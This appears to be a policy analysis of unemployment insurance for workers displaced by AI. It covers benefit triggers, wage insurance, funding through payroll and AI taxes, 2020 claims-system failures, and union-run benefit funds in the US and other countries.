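Supporters of targeted help think workers displaced by AI face particular difficulties. Brookings' *Workforce policy for the age of AI* argues that AI will affect some workers far more than others, so policy should be targeted and adaptive. AI Frontiers' *We Need a New Kind of Insurance for AI Job Loss* proposes separate insurance that would provide income support and retraining. The think tank Third Way wants federal wage insurance for older workers whose new jobs pay less because of AI.

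The United States tested this approach for 60 years through Trade Adjustment Assistance. The 1962 law required workers to show that imports resulting from trade agreements were the major cause of their job loss. For more than six years afterwards, the government approved none of the 26 petitions that workers filed. Congress loosened the test in 1974, and approvals rose to 81% of petitions in 1980. After the Reagan administration took a harder line, the approval rate fell below 15% in 1981 and 1982, although it was no easier than before to tell whether imports had closed a factory.

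The test also excluded most of the people the programme was meant to help. Autor, Dorn and Hanson estimate that Chinese imports eliminated as many as 2 million US jobs in the early to mid-2000s. Leibenluft notes that, by comparison, the programme covered about 130,000 workers a year from 2004 to 2006, and fewer than 50,000 a year began training. Even successful applicants could wait months or years, and by then many had been out of work long enough to damage their job prospects.

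It would be even harder to prove that AI caused a layoff than that imports did, because customs statistics record imports but not a firm's use of software. An employer may blame AI to hide a fall in sales, as Block may have done, while one that wants to avoid a levy on automation has a reason to blame something else. Workers may not know the cause either. A translator whose agency lost its clients to AI may never learn why the orders stopped.

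Leibenluft therefore argues that most support should be open to all displaced workers, with extra help for those whom AI affects in unusual ways. Otherwise, a low-paid worker laid off for another reason would get much less than a well-paid one who lost her job to AI. An earlier Brookings proposal for a universal adjustment benefit would also cover every displaced worker. It would enrol them automatically in career counselling and offer wage insurance and training with income support. The EU moved in this direction in 2021, when it opened its fund to workers laid off in any large restructuring, whatever the cause. Governments previously had to link the job losses to globalisation or an economic crisis.

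Universal support costs more than support limited to workers displaced by AI. If 1 million people took lower-paid jobs, 300,000 of them because of AI, wage insurance averaging $6,000 per person would cost $6 billion for everyone and $1.8 billion for the workers AI had displaced. A perfect test of who lost work to AI would save $4.2 billion, but real tests fall far short of that, as the trade programme shows. The extra money would not be wasted, because losing a salary does the same damage to a household whatever the cause.

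Targeted help may have one political advantage, since visible compensation might make people more willing to accept AI. Margalit found that in the 2004 US election, voters punished the governing party more for job losses caused by foreign competition than for other job losses, and more still where the government had denied many workers trade assistance. In 2016, Donald Trump won a slightly smaller share of the vote in counties with more approved petitions for that assistance. These are correlations, however, and Margalit's result also suggests that rejected claimants remember the rejection.

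Leibenluft suggests a compromise in which anyone who loses a job in a listed high-risk occupation qualifies automatically. An office could check a job title in minutes, although employers and workers would argue about titles and the list would soon be out of date. The rule would also leave out graduates whom firms never hired, who have no previous job title to check and no old salary on which to base wage insurance. Implacement foundations can take them on as jobseekers, as Austria's already do with many people under 25.

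## Triggers, funding and claims processing

A list of high-risk occupations would act as a trigger by determining in advance who gets extra support. Countries' current triggers mostly depend on the unemployment rate. They matter to people whose insurance runs out before they find work, who could be most claimants after a wave of AI job losses.

### Extra weeks of benefit

Congress created Extended Benefits, the permanent American programme, in 1970. Under its basic rule, a state pays 13 more weeks of benefits when its insured unemployment rate, which counts only people drawing benefits, is at least 5% and at least 20% higher than in the same period of the two previous years. States can add a second rule based on the total unemployment rate, which provides 13 weeks at 6.5% and 20 weeks at 8%, provided the rate is at least 10% above its level in one of the two previous years. Most states have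 not adopted this rule permanently, partly because they normally pay half the cost of the extra weeks.

The insured unemployment rate counts only people claiming benefits, so it stays low where few unemployed people get them. NELP, an American workers' rights organisation, reports in *The Unemployment Insurance Modernization and Recession Readiness Act Will Help Workers* that less than 13% of the unemployed received benefits in Kentucky, Florida, North Carolina and Virginia in 2023. At 13%, total unemployment would have to approach 40% before the insured rate reached 5%. The share receiving benefits would rise in a slump, because newly unemployed people are more likely to qualify, but probably not by enough.

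The comparison with earlier years causes a different problem when jobs do not come back. Suppose unemployment in a state rises from 5% to 8% and stays there. For two years, the rate is well above the rate in at least one of the two comparison years. In the third year, both comparison years are at 8%, so the rate would have to reach 8.8% for the extra weeks to continue. They stop, although just as many people are out of work. For this reason, Congress temporarily let states compare with a third year after the 2007–2009 recession.

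Congress passed nine temporary extensions, in 1958, 1961, 1971, 1974, 1982, 1991, 2002, 2008 and 2020. The first two came before the permanent programme existed. Congress did not pass an extension for the recession that began in July 1990 until November 1991, and it took a year to pass one for the recession that began in March 2001.

Canada adjusts its insurance in smaller steps. The government recalculates the unemployment rate of 62 regions every month. Someone with 1,820 hours of work gets 36 weeks of benefit where the rate is 6% or lower, and about two more weeks for each additional percentage point, up to 45 weeks. This response is quick but small. When American tariffs hit Canadian industry in 2025, the government made a separate decision to give long-serving workers 20 more weeks.

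France cut the length of unemployment benefits by 25% in 2023, but it restores the lost months for people whose benefits run out if the national unemployment rate reaches 9% or rises by 0.8 percentage points in a quarter. Poland pays benefits for a year instead of six months in districts where unemployment is more than 1.5 times the national average. Poland's rule can work even when the national rate is low, but it could miss job losses among clerks and translators, who do not all live in the same district.

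### What a national rate misses

If occupations with a share s of all jobs lose a fraction d of them, and a fraction f of the people affected are still unemployed, the unemployment rate rises by roughly

Δu = s × d × f

If occupations with 5% of all jobs lose a fifth of them, unemployment rises by 0.05 × 0.2, or one percentage point, even if everyone who loses a job stays unemployed (f = 1). If 40% of these workers move to other jobs or retire, it rises by 0.6 points. The table assumes that nobody does either and that American unemployment starts at 4.3%.

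| Rule | What it requires | Does the shock set it off? |
|---|---|---|
| US Extended Benefits, basic rule | Insured rate of 5% | No, the rate reaches about 2.3% |
| US Extended Benefits, optional rule | Total rate of 6.5% | No, the rate reaches 5.3% |
| France | 9%, or a rise of 0.8 points in a quarter | Only if nearly all the losses come within three months or unemployment is already close to 9% |
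| Canada | One more point in the region | Yes, for about two more weeks |
| Wyden and Bennet's 2025 bill | 5.5%, or a national rise of half a point within a year | Yes if the losses take one year, no if they take two |

A state with twice the national share of these jobs would go from 4.3% to 6.3% and still miss the optional American threshold.

Anthropic (2026) also proposes tying support to the unemployment rate. Governments would prepare when it reached around 5%. At around 10% they would expand unemployment insurance and payments for people who have exhausted it, and above historical peaks they would consider lasting redistribution. US unemployment has reached 10% in only three episodes since the Second World War, in 1982–83, 2009 and 2020. These thresholds would suit a general collapse in demand for labour, but support would come far too late if only a few professions were lost, although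 Anthropic also wants governments to watch wages, underemployment and labour force participation.

### The Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act

Senator Wyden and three other Democrats published a bill in October 2026 that would change both the triggers and the ordinary rules for unemployment benefits. CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* (2026) reports that it would double the duration of benefits to 52 weeks if the jobless rate jumped. *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears* (Blake, 2026) puts the threshold at 8.5%.

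The total could be higher than 52 weeks. The Office of Senator Bennet's *Unemployment Insurance Modernization and Recession Readiness Act of 2025* (2025) summarises the bill's forerunner, which offered 13 extra weeks at 5.5% unemployment, 26 at 6.5%, 39 at 7.5% and 52 at 8.5%, on top of the regular 26, for a maximum of 78. That version also had the federal government pay the whole cost, dropped the comparison with earlier years from the insured-rate rule, and abolished the 13-week wait before a state can start a new period of extra benefits. People who had started drawing the extra weeks could finish them even if unemployment fell. These changes are sensible, and because the thresholds depend on the level of unemployment, the extra weeks would remain available for as long as unemployment stayed high.

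For a concentrated shock, the minimum standards may matter more than the triggers. The U.S. Senate's draft *Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act* (2026) would require every state, by January 2028 at the latest, to pay benefits for at least 26 weeks. The weekly benefit would be 75% of the claimant's average weekly pay in their best quarter, up to a state maximum of at least two-thirds of the average wage. If California's average weekly wage is about $1,750, its maximum would rise from $450 to nearly $1,170, and the analyst on $150,000 would get 40% of her pay instead of 16%. States would also have to count the latest completed quarter if a claimant would otherwise fail the earnings test, which would help a graduate laid off in August from a job she started in January.

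The bill would also widen coverage. The Senate Finance Committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security* (2026) lists the jobseeker's allowance, which would be open to gig workers, and Transition Wages for people who retrain after losing work to AI. Blake says Transition Wages would provide up to 26 more weeks of support. In the 2025 version, the allowance was $250 a week, and freelancers with documented earnings could have had it topped up to about 75% of their past income, but only when national unemployment was above 7.5%. A freelance translator's top-up would thus have depended on a rate that job losses in translation would hardly change.

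Blake notes that the proposals are drafts and are unlikely to pass a committee that Republicans control. They lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

### Triggers for one occupation

A trigger could instead depend on unemployment in a single occupation, but American survey samples are small at that level. The monthly household survey covers about 60,000 households. An occupation with 0.5% of all jobs might have 250 workers in the sample, of whom ten would be unemployed at a rate of 4%. The margin of error would be more than two percentage points either way, so an office could easily pay extra weeks of benefits when they weren't warranted, or miss a real collapse. Germany could do better, because employers there report each employee's occupation to the social insurance system.

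Counting jobs also captures losses from posts that firms leave empty, which hardly show in claims. But a falling count doesn't prove that people are out of work, since some professions shrink through retirement.

A better measure might be the share of claimants from an occupation who run out of benefits. American states already estimate which claimants are likely to run out, so that they can send them to job-search help. A state could add weeks of benefits for an occupation once half of its recent claimants had reached the 26-week limit. By the earlier calculation, that would happen if the monthly chance of finding work fell to 5%, but not if it stayed at 30%. Nobody would have to prove that AI was the cause. However, the first people to run out would have to wait for the figures before getting extra weeks, and the rule could seem unfair to a cleaner who searched as long as an accountant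 but got fewer weeks of benefits.

A long standard benefit duration avoids all these thresholds, and most of its extra cost would come when jobs were scarce. If 30% of claimants find work each month, the average claimant draws 2.9 months of a six-month benefit, and extending the benefit to two years adds 0.4 months, or 13%. If only 5% find work each month, the extension adds 8.9 months to an average of 5.3, raising spending per claimant by 167%. The calculation leaves out the effect of longer benefits on job search, which would raise the cost in good times.

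### Who pays in

German employers and employees each pay 1.3% of gross pay, up to the earnings ceiling, into one national unemployment insurance fund. The fund had about €26 billion in reserve before the pandemic and spent it all on short-time work, after which the federal government covered the gap from general taxation. Australia pays for JobSeeker entirely from general taxation, so it has no fund that could run out, but the benefit competes with all other government spending.

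Each US state has its own unemployment insurance trust fund, which employers fill through a payroll tax. Federal law requires states to tax at least the first $7,000 of each employee's annual pay. California taxes only that minimum, while Washington state taxes more than $70,000. Under a $7,000 limit, an employer taxed at the same rate for both pays as much for a cleaner as for an analyst, and most of the money comes in early in the year or when someone starts a new job. A fall in hiring therefore reduces revenue even without layoffs.

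When a state's unemployment insurance fund is empty, the state borrows from the federal government. If it does not repay in time, the federal tax on its employers rises each year. California still owed roughly $20 billion five years after the pandemic began. Equitable Growth reports that many states cut the share of lost pay that benefits replaced after the 2007–2009 recession because their funds were low, which weakened the system for the next recession.

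American states also charge employers for layoffs by basing a firm's tax rate on how much its former staff have claimed. In principle this makes a firm consider some of the cost it passes to the fund. In California the top rate is 6.2%, or $434 a year for each employee. Suppose a firm there replaces 50 of its 100 staff with software and each of them draws $450 a week for 26 weeks. The claims cost $585,000, while the firm pays at most $21,700 a year for the remaining 50 employees. Because the firm pays the tax only on the staff it keeps, its bill at the top rate falls as it replaces more people.

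France has a milder version for a few sectors, in which firms whose contracts end more often than their competitors' pay a higher contribution. It is meant to discourage repeated short contracts rather than automation. A one-off charge for each dismissal, like the layoff tax discussed under short-time work, would come closer to the real cost of a layoff. Charges linked to claims also give employers a reason to contest workers' claims, and the Economic Policy Institute's proposed reforms include aligning employers' incentives with workers' access to benefits.

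### Fewer wages to tax, more claims to pay

Suppose contributions have to cover benefits each year. If benefits replace a share b of pay and a share u of insured workers draws them, the contribution rate has to be

c = b × u / (1 − u)

With a replacement rate (b) of 50% and unemployment (u) at 3%, the contribution rate (c) is 1.5% of pay. If u rises to 8%, c rises to 4.3%. In a short recession, a fund can draw on its reserves until jobs return. After a permanent loss, it would have to keep the higher rate, which makes each remaining employee more expensive and software more attractive. The rate has to rise further if the people who lose their jobs earned more than average, because their benefits are based on their old pay while contributions are based on the lower average pay of those still employed.

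General taxation has a wider base, but it also relies heavily on wages. Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo estimated in 2020 that the United States taxes labour at 25% to 34% and investment in equipment and software at about 5%. In a simpler example, total income is 100, of which 60 is wages taxed at 30% and 40 is profits taxed at 15%. Revenue is 18 + 6 = 24. If AI moves 5 from wages to profits, revenue falls to 16.5 + 6.75 = 23.25. If all growth then went to profits, total income would have to grow by 5% to bring revenue back to 24. Contributions that depend on wages alone would still be a twelfth lower.

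Dynan and colleagues assume a loss of 6% of American workers spread over 30 years, which would give Congress time to change tax rates. In a rough calculation for a sudden loss, 5 million Americans earning $70,000 a year lose their jobs within a year. Wages fall by $350 billion and taxes on them by about $105 billion. Half a year of unemployment insurance at $450 a week costs another $58 billion. If employers keep the whole saving as profit and pay 15% tax on it, the treasury recovers $52 billion, leaving a gap of about $111 billion, or 0.35% of GDP. In the second year the gap shrinks to $52 billion, mostly because the insurance has ended.

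The federal budget could absorb that, since it ran a far larger deficit in 2020. The state funds would struggle, because the $58 billion would more than double what they pay out in a normal year. Whether benefits survive the shock therefore depends heavily on who pays for them. The estimate covers only people who lose a job. If AI also held down everyone else's pay, much more tax revenue could be lost.

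### Taxing AI or capital

Anthropic argues that governments should borrow to pay for a sudden, temporary rise in unemployment, but that a lasting one needs new revenue. The options it lists include higher taxes on capital gains, broad taxes on consumption, and levies on AI use measured by computing power, revenue or the amount of text a model processes, though it does not yet advocate any of them. Anthropic would have to pay some of these taxes itself, and says it is willing to pay its fair share.

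Wyden's package would fund help for workers through an excise tax on data centre operators, and would end several of the operators' tax breaks. Statements of support in *Make AI Work for Americans Act* (Office of Senator Mark Kelly, 2026) describe a tax on big technology companies that would pay for training and a stronger safety net through an AI Horizon Fund.

Such taxes are poorly targeted, though they are popular because they appear to charge the companies behind the job losses. A data centre also hosts hospital records and online shops, and a levy on it rises with the amount of computing, whether or not anyone has lost work. A bank can avoid the levy by running its customer support on servers abroad. A levy on AI use is also poorly targeted, because it taxes a model that helps a nurse with paperwork as much as one that replaces a clerk. In 2024, International Monetary Fund staff advised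 against special taxes on AI for similar reasons. They preferred stronger taxes on capital income generally, and a review of tax breaks that favour replacing workers.

The case for a special tax is stronger if firms automate more than is good for them collectively, as Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas argue, because slowing automation would then be part of the tax's purpose. But the tax would have to fall on the replacement of workers, which a tax office can hardly observe.

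Capital taxes have problems too. Revenue from capital gains taxes tends to collapse when share prices do, so it would be a poor source for a fund that has to pay out in slumps. Outside the United States, a harder problem is that some of the profits may go abroad. If a German insurer replaces its clerks with an American model, part of their former wages becomes the insurer's profit, which Germany can tax, and part becomes revenue for a company in California. Consumption taxes do not depend on where firms book their profits, and Korinek and Lockwood suggest them as the main source of revenue while AI displaces labour. Displaced workers would pay these taxes too, so a government would have to return some of the money through benefits.

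### Claims systems in 2020

In spring 2020, new American unemployment claims jumped from 211,000 a week to 6.6 million, nearly ten times the previous record, set in 1982 (Evermore 2026, *AI is New. The Challenge of Mass Unemployment Isn’t*, a NELP brief). Nearly every state's computer system crashed in April. In May, crime rings flooded the new programmes with false claims, and some states temporarily stopped all payments while they worked out how to block them. By June, states were making only about half of first payments within three weeks.

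Hasty rules caused trouble long after the money arrived. Several states had asked people only once whether COVID-19 was why they were out of work. In the autumn the Labor Department told these states they needed an answer for every week, and people who did not reply to the new question counted as overpaid, even if they had never received it. Evermore still judges the programmes a success because they paid $850 billion to 53 million people. NELP campaigns for the Wyden bill, but the account of the failures matches federal auditors' findings.

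Canada's insurance system also received more claims than it could process, with nearly a million in one week of March. The government set aside most of the system's rules and paid everyone who had lost work a flat C$2,000 for four weeks, often within days. Canada replaced its main automatic stabiliser with a discretionary measure because the stabiliser was too slow. The auditor general later found C$4.6 billion in payments to people who were not entitled to them.

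Britain's Universal Credit coped better. About 950,000 people applied in the second half of March 2020, compared with 100,000 in a normal two weeks. People could already claim online, and the Department for Work and Pensions moved thousands of staff to processing claims and relaxed its checks. Most people were paid on time, which by design is about five weeks after applying. The share of spending overpaid through fraud or error rose from 9.4% to 14.5% in a year.

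An AI shock would probably not repeat these numbers. If 5% of American jobs disappeared evenly over a year, the states would get about 157,000 more claims a week, a heavy increase of roughly three-quarters but far less than thirtyfold. The load would instead build up as people who can't find work stay on benefit and have to certify every week that they are still looking. The Department of Labor's proposed rule, *Unemployment Insurance Program National Minimum Weekly Work Search Requirements* (2026), would add to it by requiring five job-search activities a week, which claimants must report before they are paid. With two million people on benefit, states would have ten million activities to record each week.

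Governments can buy better software before a crisis, but in the United States the money came during the crisis and was then cut. Evermore reports that Congress provided $2 billion in 2021 to reduce fraud and delays in unemployment insurance, then halved it in 2023, and that in 2025 the Trump administration took back money states had already received. The brief also wants to revive the Employment Service, the public job-matching office that once worked closely with unemployment insurance, so that people could discuss other uses for their skills as soon as they lost a job. This would cost far less than mass retraining, though advisers can only direct people to vacancies that exist.

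### Funds run by unions

In Denmark, Sweden and Belgium, organisations linked to trade unions pay most unemployment benefits. Danish and Swedish workers join a fund voluntarily, usually one for their occupation or level of education, and pay a monthly fee. The fund checks claims and pays benefits under national rules, supervised by a state agency. The state covers most of the cost of a rise in unemployment. Roughly three in ten workers in each of these two countries do not belong to a fund. Belgium insures all employees. Its national employment office decides who is entitled, and claimants choose whether a union or a public fund pays them.

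The staff of a fund for one profession know its labour market and would notice early if translators or accountants stopped finding work. But the fund should not have to bear the cost alone. Between 2007 and 2013, Sweden charged higher fees in funds with more unemployment, and close to half a million people left the funds within two years. Many of the people most at risk of unemployment faced the steepest increases. A fund for an occupation that AI was replacing would lose members and income in the same way.

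Union involvement did not prevent backlogs in Belgium in 2020. More than a million people were on temporary unemployment that April, and many waited weeks for their money, whether it came from a union or the public fund. Access to pay records seems to matter more than whether a union or a public body handles claims. Since October 2025, Swedish funds have calculated benefits from the monthly pay reports that employers send to the tax agency, so claimants usually no longer need a certificate from their former employer.

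Hertel-Fernandez wants to bring the model to the United States, where union membership has dropped from about a third of workers to a tenth. People who lost their jobs could choose between the state fund and one run by a certified union or workers' centre, which would pay the benefit and help with job search and training. Employers, workers and the federal government would pay for the scheme, and the state would transfer enough to the union or centre funds to cover their claimants' benefits. In a poll for the organisation that published the proposal, at least half of voters supported the idea after hearing arguments on both sides.

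The transfer would protect the new funds from the Swedish problem, because the state would keep the risk. It would not change eligibility, benefit amounts or trust fund debts, and Hertel-Fernandez accepts that Congress would have to reform those as well. Workers would get advice from people who know their trade, and unions would grow stronger, which is itself an aim of the plan. The plan's weak point is speed, because American unions would be starting from scratch, unlike Belgian unions, which have paid benefits for generations, and each claim would still need money and records from the same state systems that crashed in 2020.
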